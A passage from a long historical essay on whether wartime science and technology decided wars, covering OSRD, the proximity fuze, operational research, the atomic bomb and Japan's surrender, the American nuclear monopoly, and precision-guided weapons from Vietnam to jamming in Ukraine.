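OSRD often backed several approaches to a problem because nobody knew which would work. For penicillin, it supported chemists who hoped to make the drug synthetically, some of whom promised results within months, and helped to organise companies that grew it from mould. The chemists failed, but the mould growers, with help from other agencies, raised monthly output from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough for about 650,000 patients. However, backing both approaches may have led some companies to put off building plants, for fear that a synthetic drug would make them useless.

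OSRD worked closely with the armed forces, but not always smoothly. Each research division had liaison officers, who often moved on just as they had learned the subject. The Naval Research Laboratory saw OSRD's scientists as competitors. Soldiers sometimes misused new devices in trials and drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists into the field.

Bush also fought to keep the power to start projects that no general or admiral had requested. *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of OSRD (Baxter, 1968), gives the example of the DUKW, an amphibious truck that the services at first showed no interest in. It later carried supplies ashore at Normandy.

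In spring 1944 the US Army was short of infantry, and the draft threatened the MIT laboratory, where about a third of the research staff were under 26. On one important radar project, 17 of 19 researchers were that young, and MIT's president thought there were probably fewer than a dozen other people in the world who could do the job. Bush persuaded the War Department to intervene. OSRD and its contractors lost only 64 of the 9,766 men for whom they requested deferments, though there were many others for whom they made no request.

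### A radio inside a shell

Before the proximity fuze, anti-aircraft gunners set a clockwork fuze to burst the shell when they expected it to reach the target. A shell travels more than 200 feet in a tenth of a second, so a small timing error wasted it. The proximity fuze contained a tiny radio that sent out waves and picked up their reflection from the aircraft. The reflection mixed with the outgoing signal to produce a ripple, which grew stronger as the shell got closer. When the ripple was strong enough, the circuit set off the shell.

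The radio had to survive being fired from a gun, which subjected it to up to 20,000 times the force of gravity. Under that force, a one-ounce glass tube would press on its support with more than half a ton. British researchers had worked on the idea but had little capacity to spare, and in 1940 an American group under the physicist Merle Tuve took on most of the development. According to Baxter, Tuve's group dropped hearing-aid tubes from the roof of a three-storey building onto a concrete drive, and were encouraged by how many survived. In May 1941 they fired seven shells containing radio transmitters over water, and listeners in a boat heard at least two of them in flight.

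The US Navy agreed to full production if half the fuzes in a test batch worked. In January 1942, 52 per cent did. The research had cost little more than $1 million by then, and the navy soon committed $80 million to manufacturing. It accepted so many duds because the shells that worked were much more likely to hit. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with its second salvo, just over two years after the first tests of the tubes. At the peak, American factories made nearly two million fuzes a month for about $20 each.

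In 1943, American ships fired about 9,100 five-inch shells with proximity fuzes and 27,200 with time fuzes at aircraft. The navy credited the proximity fuzes with 51 per cent of the hits. That makes each proximity-fuzed shell about three times as effective as a time-fuzed one, although crews may have saved the proximity fuzes for the best targets.

A new magnetron radar from the MIT laboratory helped British gunners against the V-1, and their aiming machines came from Bell. In a foreword to Baxter's book, Bush credits the fuze with ending the V-1 attack on London, which overstates the role of one part of the defences.

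American commanders did not let their armies use the fuze against ground troops in Europe until December 1944, because the Germans might have found an unexploded shell, copied the fuze and used it against Allied bombers. Tests had suggested that it could make howitzers ten times as effective against soldiers in trenches, because shells would burst above them at the right height. The Allies gave up almost two years of possible use on land, and Germany was already close to defeat when their armies began using the fuze there.

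### Better results from the same equipment

Operational research is the scientific study of how armed forces use the equipment they already have. One of its leaders was Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had fought at Jutland as a young naval officer.

In 1941 the RAF's Coastal Command usually set its aerial depth charges to explode at about 100 feet, assuming that a U-boat would see an aircraft coming and have time to dive that far. The physicist E.J. Williams, who worked with Blackett, noticed that by the time a U-boat had reached that depth, the aircraft's crew no longer knew where it was. They could aim well at a U-boat still near the surface, but a charge had to explode within about 20 feet of a submarine to destroy it, and theirs exploded too deep. Williams recommended a setting of 25 feet, to give aircraft a good chance against the U-boats their crews could aim at.

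Before the change, attacks on submerged U-boats sank 1 per cent of them and damaged 14 per cent. Afterwards they sank 7 per cent and damaged 11 per cent. The total share sunk or damaged rose only from 15 to 18 per cent, so the main gain was that more of the boats hit were sunk. Some of the improvement came from a more powerful explosive, which Coastal Command introduced in 1942, and crews were also gaining experience. But the new setting cost almost nothing and required no new aircraft.

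Blackett's group then studied convoy size. The Admiralty preferred convoys of about 40 ships and did not normally allow more than 60, because it thought larger ones were more dangerous. But in records from 1941 and 1942, convoys of fewer than 40 ships had lost an average of 2.5 per cent of their ships, and larger ones only 1.1 per cent.

This could have been a coincidence, so the group looked for a reason. As in 1917, size barely affected a convoy's chance of being found. Once a U-boat got past the escorts, it sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because even a small convoy contained more targets than a U-boat could attack. The U-boat's chance of getting past depended on how closely the escorts were spaced.

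A larger convoy needs few extra escorts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 ships fill a circle with a radius of 2 miles, and the escorts sail 3 miles outside it. The escorts then form a ring with a radius of 5 miles, which is 31 miles around. Eighty ships at the same spacing fill a circle with a radius of 2.8 miles, so their escorts' ring is about 37 miles around. Seven escorts on the larger ring are as closely spaced as six on the smaller one. If the 80 ships sailed as two convoys of 40, they would need twelve.

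Blackett later recalled deciding that he would send his own children across the Atlantic in a large convoy. The Admiralty raised the limit on convoy size in 1943, and in 1944 a convoy of more than 160 ships crossed without loss. But most of the change came after the crisis in the Atlantic had passed. The figures had been available for months before anyone analysed them.

### How Germany organised its scientists

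Germany still had plenty of able scientists after the Nazis drove out more than a tenth of its university physicists, including several Nobel prizewinners. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and German researchers led the world in rockets and nerve gas. Germany could also organise a large project, such as the V-2 at Peenemünde.

In Bush's account, the German programme was split between groups that hated one another more than the enemy, and Hitler constantly interfered. Bush was on the winning side, and his explanation is only partly convincing. The German army, navy, air force and post office did run separate research, and the Reich Research Council, which was supposed to coordinate science, had little control over them. But Bush also describes British research as fragmented and says it succeeded despite this.

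A more important difference may be that nobody in Germany had both Bush's overview and his access to the head of government. Germany had also drafted many scientists when it expected a short war. It didn't begin a large effort to bring several thousand of them back until the end of 1943, when little time was left for new research to affect the fighting. Better organisation would have helped, but it wouldn't have supplied the nickel for jet engines or the fuel to train pilots.

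### Did science decide the war?

Bush thought the partnership between scientists, industry and the military created weapons on a scale that "determined the outcome". The main rival explanation is that the Allies had far greater resources. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Allied powers had about twice the economic output of the Axis in 1942 and about three times as much in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944 they built more than twice as many combat aircraft as the Axis and more than four times as many tanks. In Harrison's account, Germany and Japan could win early because they were better prepared, but the Allies' larger economies gave them the advantage as the war went on.

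Richard Overy, a British historian, objects in *Why the Allies Won* (1995) that resources do not automatically produce victory. In 1943 the Soviet Union made 24,000 tanks from 8 million tons of steel, while Germany made 17,000 from 30 million tons. The comparison exaggerates the difference in efficiency, since Germany used much of its steel for other things and the Soviet Union received trucks and other equipment from its allies. But it shows that a country can win with simple designs in large numbers and an army that learns from its defeats.

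The timing is also a problem for Bush's view, because OSRD can have had very little to do with two Soviet victories. The Soviet army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941 and had destroyed a German army at Stalingrad by February 1943, only a month after *Helena* fired the first successful proximity fuzes.

Phillips O'Brien's *How the War Was Won* (2015) is more favourable to the scientists. He points out that Germany and Japan put much more of their production into aircraft, ships and related weapons than into tanks. The Allies destroyed much of this equipment at sea or in the air, or kept it from reaching the front, and radar was very useful for that. But counting equipment leaves out the soldiers, and most German soldiers who died in the war were fighting the Soviet army. Allied air and sea power also depended on factories, and on shipyards that built ships faster than the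 U-boats sank them.

If Allied scientists had gone back to their ordinary work in 1940 while Axis research continued as it did, the Allies would probably still have won the war. But they would have had no microwave radar, no proximity fuze and much less penicillin, so they would have lost more ships and men and might have invaded France later. If the scientists had stopped in 1935, Britain would also have lacked Chain Home, and its survival in 1940 would have been much less certain.

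Apart from the atomic bomb, no product of the programme could have transformed the war by itself. But the effects of modest improvements can multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radar doubles the number of U-boats an aircraft finds, better tactics double the share it reaches before they dive, and shallower depth charges double the share it sinks. The same aircraft now sinks eight times as many. If the enemy then finds a way to defeat the radar, the aircraft still sinks four times as many as it did originally. Such a set of improvements is harder to counter than one wonder weapon, and the failure of one project does less damage. However, these improvements only help where there are aircraft, and the Allies had almost none over the mid-Atlantic until 1943.

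### After 1945

At the wartime peak, almost an eighth of new American patents came from government-funded research, more than five times the pre-war share. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used OSRD's contract records to compare patenting across combinations of a county and a technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in the combinations that later got OSRD money and those that didn't. By 1970, the most heavily funded combinations were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with no funding.

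Middlesex was an extreme case. Its electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and then climbed to ten times the pre-war level by 1960. Gross and Sampat think later government money helped but was not essential, because firms moved in or started up nearby and inventors built on one another's work. OSRD had chosen the best laboratories, so some of these places might have pulled ahead anyway. The similar trends before the war make that less likely but don't rule it out.

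The United States also moved ahead of other countries in the technologies OSRD had funded, although the war had damaged many of its competitors. OSRD closed soon after the war, but the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that developed the proximity fuze still works on weapons for the navy.

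## Was the atomic bomb the exception?

The atomic bomb is the wartime invention that people most often call decisive. Vannevar Bush's organisation also ran the early research on it. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and Japan announced its surrender within a week of the second bombing. The United States was already winning, so the bombs could have changed when and how the war ended, but very probably not who won. No other country had the bomb for the next four years, and the United States gained surprisingly little from this monopoly.

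### The Manhattan Project

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomber could carry enough uranium-235 for an explosion. But uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other possible explosive was plutonium, which has to be made in a nuclear reactor.

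President Roosevelt approved a faster programme in October 1941, and in 1942 the US Army took it over as the Manhattan Project. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, about two and a half times as much as the V-2. More than 80 per cent of the money went on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. The B-29 bomber, which carried the weapons, cost even more, at about $3 billion.

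The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima. The Army could use the bomb so soon because it had built the factories before it had a weapon, and because a single bomb was enough to destroy a city. Germany had taken the same gamble with its V-2 factory and gained nothing. Even with so little time between test and use, the atomic bomb came too late to use against Germany, the enemy that had first worried the scientists.

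### Japan in August 1945

By August, submarines and mines had cut off most of Japan's imports, and American bombers had burned 66 of its cities. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) estimated that air attacks, including the atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 people in nine months. The worst ordinary raid, on Tokyo in March, killed about 100,000, significantly more, Joffe notes, than died in Nagasaki. The Tokyo raid took nearly 300 bombers, whereas one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima. Joffe concludes that the atomic bombs "confirmed rather than caused" Japan's demise.

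But a beaten country doesn't have to surrender. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who lived through the firebombing of Tokyo as a child, told Stars and Stripes that surrender is a political decision and requires political will.

Japan's leaders had two hopes of avoiding unconditional surrender. The army's plan, Ketsu Go, was to inflict such heavy losses on the first American landing that the United States would negotiate. The army correctly guessed that the Americans planned to land in southern Kyushu. The government also drafted men aged 15 to 60 and women aged 17 to 40 into a militia. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, wanted the Soviet Union, which was still neutral towards Japan, to mediate a peace. According to *Learning from Truman's Decision*, the Soviets stalled Japan's diplomats while mobilising 1.5 million soldiers in the Far East.

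In late July the Allies issued the Potsdam Proclamation, which demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally. The order of events after that is central to the dispute over why Japan gave in:

| Time in Tokyo | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, morning | An atomic bomb destroys Hiroshima |
| 7 August, afternoon | Togo telegraphs Moscow for an urgent answer about mediation |
| 8 August, noon | A reply arrives: the Soviet foreign minister will see Japan's ambassador that night |
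| 8 August, 4.40 p.m. | Togo meets Emperor Hirohito |
| 8 August, 11 p.m. | The ambassador gets his meeting, and a declaration of war |
| 9 August, about 4 a.m. | Tokyo hears that Soviet troops have invaded Manchuria |
| 9 August, morning | Japan's six-man Supreme War Council meets, and hears about Nagasaki during the meeting |
| 10 August, early morning | The emperor decides to accept the Allied terms if he can keep his throne |
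| 15 August | The emperor announces the surrender by radio |

### The bomb or the Soviet invasion?

The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank think Hiroshima mattered more than the Soviet attack. When Togo met the emperor on 8 August, the emperor said that such a new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. Frank, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), adds that the reasons the emperor gave for choosing surrender included the destruction from atomic and conventional bombing, poor preparations against an invasion, and the "domestic situation", meaning the danger of a revolt. Frank found no evidence that he mentioned the Soviet Union on that occasion. The bomb also undermined Ketsu Go, because a country that could destroy cities from the air might never need to invade.

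In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, Hasegawa (2007) replies that Japan's leaders did almost nothing new after Hiroshima. The cabinet sent investigators and decided to protest about the bomb through the Red Cross. The Supreme War Council did not meet for three days, and then met within hours of learning that the Soviets had invaded Manchuria. Togo's telegram of 7 August shows that he still hoped for Soviet mediation. In *The Winning Weapon?*, Ward Wilson (2007) argues that mediation or a last battle could still have worked after Hiroshima, but that the Soviet invasion ruled out both.

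Wilson seems right that the Soviet attack ended Japan's hope of mediation, but it is less clear that it ruined Ketsu Go, the army's plan to defend the home islands. The army's chief of staff told the emperor that the attack was unfavourable but did not invalidate the plan, and the army had already moved many of its troops from Manchuria to defend Japan itself.

More recent evidence has weakened Asada's case. Historians used to think that Togo saw the emperor on the morning of 8 August, but official annals published in 2014 give the time as 4.40 p.m. Yasuaki Chijiwa, in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States* (2025), points out that the noon telegram had arrived by then, so both men presumably knew that a Soviet answer was only hours away. When the emperor spoke of ending the war, he may have meant through Soviet mediation.

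Many of the witnesses also had something to protect. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, said after the war that the bomb alone could have ended it. But he had supported the approach to Moscow, and Chijiwa thinks he may have wanted to hide that failure and shield the emperor. Hasegawa and Asada argued over such sources in *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, and Asada noted that the Japanese government had systematically destroyed its records before the occupation began.

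The emperor's statements are also hard to interpret. His broadcast to the public mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet Union, and his message to the armed forces two days later did the reverse. Frank attributes the difference to the audiences. Two of Japan's three main overseas commands had said they would not obey an order to surrender, and a Soviet army threatened them in a way the bomb did not. Frank therefore thinks the bomb persuaded the emperor to surrender, while the Soviet attack helped make the army comply. Hasegawa objects that only one account says the emperor cited the bomb at the conference where he decided to surrender, and its writer wasn't there.

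Hasegawa has the better explanation for why the council took up the Allied terms on 9 August, since the Soviet attack had just destroyed the only peace plan the government was pursuing. But that was only three days after Hiroshima. The government took a day to learn how bad the damage was, and the prime minister got a scientist's report confirming an atomic bomb only on the evening of 8 August. Hiroshima had not produced a surrender by the next morning, but we can't tell from the timing what would have happened by the end of the month, especially if the Soviet Union had refused to mediate but not attacked.

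### Would Japan have surrendered anyway?

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any planned invasion. The historian Barton Bernstein later showed that the Survey's own evidence did not support this. For instance, one former prime minister had told its interviewers that the war would probably have lasted all year without the bomb. In July 1945 Allied planners assumed that organised resistance would continue until November 1946.

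Hasegawa thinks that even without the bombs, the Soviet attack would almost certainly have led Japan to surrender before 1 November, when the Americans planned to land on Kyushu. Bernstein called this "far more likely than not" in an article that Hasegawa quotes. In a later reply to a critic, Bernstein wrote that waiting for the Soviets and softening the surrender terms "might well" have worked. Hasegawa also thinks the two bombs alone would not have been enough. But the United States expected to have seven bombs by November, and he admits he can't say how many it would have taken.

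Ending the war even a few weeks earlier would have saved many lives. Frank estimates that it killed an average of 100,000 to 150,000 people a month in China alone, while the two atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 200,000. If the bombs ended the war a couple of months early, they may have saved more people than they killed, even without being decisive in the strict sense. But it is disputed whether they ended it early.

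The bombs could also have affected the terms of peace. Japan's leaders wanted a settlement with no occupation, which would have left the old order in charge. By early August some American commanders were losing confidence in the Kyushu landing, because decoded messages showed roughly as many defenders as attackers. If the landing had failed, or a blockade had dragged on while Japan starved, the United States would still have won the war, but it might have settled for less.

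### The American monopoly

The United States built bombs slowly at first. These are the official counts of its stockpile, which it kept secret at the time:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Early atomic bombs would also have been awkward to use. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that in the late 1940s a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Each bomb weighed about five tons, and the crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist the bomb aboard. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry it, all from one base in New Mexico.

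James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at a conference in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next few years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia.

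In June 1948 the Soviets blocked the roads, railways and canals into the western half of Berlin. The United States sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, but they were not the modified kind that could carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly on atomic bombs had not stopped him from starting the blockade. It may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport aircraft, though he had other reasons to avoid a war.

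The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the American test. That July, the CIA had estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The bomb closely copied the one used on Nagasaki, thanks largely to spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American design. Spying probably saved a year or two at most, because Soviet physicists had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951, and a shortage of uranium also held back their early work.

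### Why the monopoly brought so little

The simplest reason is that the United States couldn't be confident of winning a war with so few bombs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the existing plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They thought the attack, if it went well, would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

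Some people, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it could build its own bomb. But in 1947 the United States had 13 bombs and had sent most of its wartime army home. By the time it had enough bombs to do much more damage, its nuclear monopoly was nearly over.

The threat was also out of proportion to most disputes. Stalin could reasonably doubt that Americans would destroy Moscow over the government of Poland. President Truman told advisers in July 1948 that the bomb wasn't a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. A country's threat to use such a weapon is easier to believe if it is defending itself or its closest allies from invasion, so the bomb was more useful for preventing an attack than for making another government change its policy.

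### Does nuclear superiority help in a crisis?

Political scientists still disagree about this. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The country with more weapons achieved its main aims about half the time, and the country with fewer did so about one time in six.

Kroenig explains this as a contest in taking risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either side would lose 5 units by giving way, while in a nuclear war the stronger side would lose 50 and the weaker side 100. The stronger side should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 10 per cent, but the weaker side should back down at 5 per cent. If they would instead lose 1,000 and 1,100 in a war, their limits are almost the same, at 0.5 and 0.45 per cent. Superiority should therefore matter much less once both sides can destroy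 each other, and a small difference in how much they care about the dispute could easily outweigh it.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion by studying about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state threatened force to make another state give something up or change its behaviour. About a fifth of the threats succeeded when the state making them had nuclear weapons, and nearly a third when it did not. They argue that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for seizing territory and that using them would bring a huge backlash, so the other side often doesn't believe the threat.

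Both results could be correct, because Kroenig's includes countries that were defending what they already had. Neither study is close to a controlled experiment. The United States was involved in many of the crises Kroenig studied, and it usually had other advantages besides a larger arsenal. Nuclear states may also make more ambitious demands, or get what they want from weak countries without an explicit threat. Kroenig's crises all came after 1949, so they can't show how much a nuclear monopoly helps. The record of 1945–49 fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's result better.

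### Wars between nuclear powers

The bomb may have ended a war that the United States was already winning. It had a larger effect on later wars, because governments could no longer expect to gain much from trying to conquer a country with a secure nuclear arsenal.

The United States lost its lead in atomic bombs when other countries built their own, much as Britain had lost its lead in dreadnoughts, but nobody found a countermeasure that could reliably protect a city. On one day in August 1944, only four V-1s got through to London, but they would have wrecked much of the city if each had carried a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima.

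This mutual danger took time to develop. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five. By the late 1960s both had missiles in underground silos and on submarines, and neither could hope to destroy all of the other's in a surprise attack. AI might change that if it could find the submarines. Nuclear weapons did stalemate each other, but they had an enormous effect by making each great power give up on conquering its rival. Joffe understates this effect when he says that they ended up "devaluing and stalemating" themselves as they spread. Alliances and the memory of two world wars probably also explain part of the peace.

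Nuclear powers still fought, but within limits. China sent its army against American forces in Korea in 1950, although it had no atomic bomb, and the war ended roughly where it had begun. Soviet pilots fought American ones there, and both governments kept it secret. In 1999 India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons the year before, fought for more than two months in the mountains of Kashmir. India ordered its aircraft not to cross the line dividing the two sides, though this made the Pakistani positions harder to attack.

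## Did precision-guided weapons break the pattern?

Nuclear weapons were too destructive to be much use in most disputes, but from the 1960s the United States also developed precision-guided bombs, shells and missiles, which correct their course towards a chosen target after release. These weapons gave the country an unusually long lead and helped it defeat Iraq's army twice with very few losses of its own. They did not bring it victory in the long wars that followed in Iraq and Afghanistan, and other countries have since learned to jam them, copy them or build cheaper ones.

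### How a bomb finds its target

To guide a bomb by laser, someone in an aircraft or on the ground points an infrared beam at the target. A detector in the bomb's nose, divided into quarters, picks up the reflection. If more light falls on the left side, the fins steer the bomb left until the light is even. The method is very accurate, but cloud, smoke or dust can block the beam.

The best-known early test of precision-guided weapons was at North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa bridge, which carried a road and a railway over the Ma river. From 1965 American forces flew 871 sorties against it, mostly with unguided bombs, and lost 11 aircraft. They damaged the bridge repeatedly but didn't bring it down. On 13 May 1972, 14 Phantoms attacked it with laser-guided bombs and knocked a span off its support, with no aircraft lost.

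Dividing 871 by 14 exaggerates the improvement, because some of the 1972 bombs weighed 3,000 pounds and most of the earlier ones only 750. Laser-guided bombs also needed clear weather, and cloud had kept the attackers from using them on a raid two weeks earlier. North Vietnam later repaired the bridge, so the Americans had to bomb it again that year.

Even so, accuracy has a huge effect on the number of bombs an attacker needs. The usual measure is the radius within which half the bombs land. Take a target that a bomb will destroy if it lands within 10 metres, and assume that misses scatter evenly in all directions along a bell curve:

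| Half the bombs land within | Chance that one bomb destroys the target | Bombs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 0.7% | 333 |
| 10 metres | 50% | 4 |
| 5 metres | 94% | 1 |

Satellite guidance removed the need for clear weather. A receiver in the bomb picks up time signals from at least four Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites and uses the delays to calculate its distance from each one, and therefore its position. The bomb then steers towards coordinates that the crew has loaded. American aircraft first used such bombs in combat in 1999, against Serbia. In May that year, five of them hit their intended target in Belgrade, a building that the planners had chosen without realising it was the Chinese embassy.

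### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days from 17 January 1991, then drove them out of Kuwait in a ground attack that lasted about 100 hours. The coalition had about 795,000 troops and lost about 240 of them in combat, or fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle estimates that Germany's loss rate in its quick victories of 1939–40 was more than 20 times as high. Nobody counted the Iraqi dead properly, and estimates of military deaths range from a few thousand to more than 20,000.

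Only about 8 per cent of the munitions that coalition aircraft used were guided, but these accounted for about 84 per cent of the munitions' cost. Television viewers, however, saw one bomb after another fly neatly into a building. Dougherty (2026), in *Beast in the Machine*, recalls the bomb that went down the central ventilation shaft of Iraq's air defence headquarters.

In 1997, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported that the Pentagon and its contractors were wrong to claim "one target, one bomb". In the cases they examined, aircraft dropped at least two laser-guided bombs on every target and four on average. The Air Force had credited its F-117 stealth aircraft with an 80 per cent hit rate. The auditors put the rate at between 41 and 60 per cent, partly because some of the claimed hits had no video or other evidence.

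This was a fair correction to the advertising, but four bombs per target was still far better than the results at Thanh Hoa. Finding targets was a more serious problem. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers throughout the war, and investigators later could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any.

The coalition would very probably have won in 1991 without guided weapons, since it controlled the air and had far better-trained troops and the world's richest countries behind it, but it would have lost more people. The smaller losses may have affected later decisions more than they affected the war itself. The US Senate had authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47, at a time when many Americans expected thousands of deaths, and it was easier to argue for the next war after a victory with so few coalition deaths.

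### Technology or Iraqi mistakes?

In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle argues that neither better technology nor Iraqi incompetence alone would have produced such low losses, and that each magnified the other's effect.

His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On 26 February, American cavalry ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, during a sandstorm. The Americans had thermal sights, so they could see through the blowing sand. But the Iraqis had also failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so they had almost no warning. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in below ground level. The piles showed the Americans where to aim, and the shells went straight through them. One American troop with nine tanks destroyed about 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes and lost nobody.

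In Biddle's computer reconstruction of the battle, American losses rose sharply both when he removed the thermal sights and when he kept them but corrected the Iraqi mistakes. He also points out that the US Marines attacked elsewhere with older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles and still had very low losses.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts replied in 1997 that Biddle had made too much of one ground battle, which took place after more than five weeks of bombing. Air attack had worn down Iraqi units, cut their supplies and encouraged desertion. By one official estimate, Iraq's strength in the area fell from about 336,000 to little more than 200,000 before the ground war began. Air attack also helped make the Iraqis look passive. When Iraqi divisions attacked the Saudi town of Khafji at the end of January, an American radar aircraft tracked their columns and bombers broke them up. After that,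 Iraqi generals may have had good reason to keep their tanks still.

I find this a good argument about movement, but it doesn't explain the badly built positions or the missing lookouts. It also doesn't explain why Republican Guard units that still had most of their tanks, and were willing to fight, did so little damage.

The 1999 Kosovo war gives some support to each side. The Serbian army hid its vehicles and built decoys, as Biddle would recommend. NATO claimed during the war to have hit about 120 tanks, but its investigators later found only 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns. Yet Serbia gave in after 78 days, and NATO had lost nobody in combat. The war is probably the best case for air power deciding a war by itself, though Russia had also stopped backing Serbia and NATO was discussing an invasion.

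### A revolution in military affairs?

After 1991 many American strategists believed they were seeing a "revolution in military affairs", in which new technology, organisations and doctrine together make older ways of fighting obsolete. Admiral William Owens proposed a "system of systems" that would connect every sensor to every weapon, and so find and destroy targets across a whole theatre of war.

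Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recounts that Gray was sceptical of the new systems in 1996. Gray accepted that they could sometimes be decisive, but he expected the advantage to be short-lived because enemies would adapt to whatever had worked last time. He thought the technology would spread especially fast because so much of it came from commercial companies, and that a force that depended on information would be vulnerable to anyone who could interrupt it. He also thought it odd to concentrate on fighting the Gulf War again, only better, when many people expected the next wars to be against guerrillas.

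These were good predictions about what would happen, but the American lead lasted longer than "short-lived" suggests. Few countries could afford the satellites, surveillance aircraft and training that made guided weapons useful, and American forces kept using more of them:

| War | Approximate guided share of bombs and missiles |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 30% |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 60% |
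| Iraq, 2003 | 68% |

### After Kabul and Baghdad fell

In October 2001 the United States attacked the Taliban government of Afghanistan, which had sheltered al-Qaeda. Small teams of special forces used lasers and satellite coordinates to direct bombs onto Taliban positions, while Afghan allies did most of the fighting on the ground. Kabul fell in just over five weeks. In 2003 American forces invaded Iraq and took Baghdad in three weeks.

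The enemy began adapting during the first campaign. In March 2002 the Americans attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley, a small area they had watched intensively beforehand. Biddle reports that they had still found fewer than half of the enemy positions before American infantry ran into them.

About 140 Americans had died in Iraq by 1 May 2003, when President George W. Bush declared major combat over, and nearly 4,500 by the time American troops left in 2011. Insurgents wore civilian clothes, lived among other people and buried bombs beside roads instead of massing in the desert. A bomb that lands within five metres of its aim point is little help to a soldier who doesn't know which house to aim at, and if he chooses the wrong one he makes new enemies. In Afghanistan, the Taliban outlasted the Americans and retook Kabul in August 2021.

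One could object that the weapons worked and the politicians failed. Weisiger argues something similar, that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on either country. An American army officer whom Wirtz taught said more bluntly, "Precision strikes are not effective when the opponent's ideology is the target." I think this is right, and it seriously limits any weapon whose owner wants to do more than destroy an army.

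### Jamming in Ukraine

Guided weapons faced a much harder test after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because Russia had spent decades preparing to interfere with them. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are very faint at ground level, and a transmitter a few kilometres away can drown them out. A jammed shell has to rely on its own motion sensors, whose errors grow during the flight. If the typical error goes from 5 metres back to 100 metres, the chance of a hit in the earlier example falls from 94 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

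Something similar happened to Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell that took years to develop. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later. In May 2024 The Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, also reported that the rate had fallen below 10 per cent and that Ukraine had stopped using the shell. American engineers have since improved some satellite-guided weapons with better antennas and software.

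Before the war, President Vladimir Putin boasted about Russia's hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Ukraine has intercepted many of them, and those that got through did little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

Small attack drones took over many of the strikes. Wirtz cites an estimate that ten such drones, at about $500 each, can immobilise a Russian tank worth $10 million. Drones now cause most Russian casualties, according to Scharre (2026), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

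Drones are as easy to jam as the Excalibur artillery shell. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) quotes a British estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and CNAS (2024) judged that electronic warfare was the best defence against them. Both sides also used software to find drone pilots and then attacked them.

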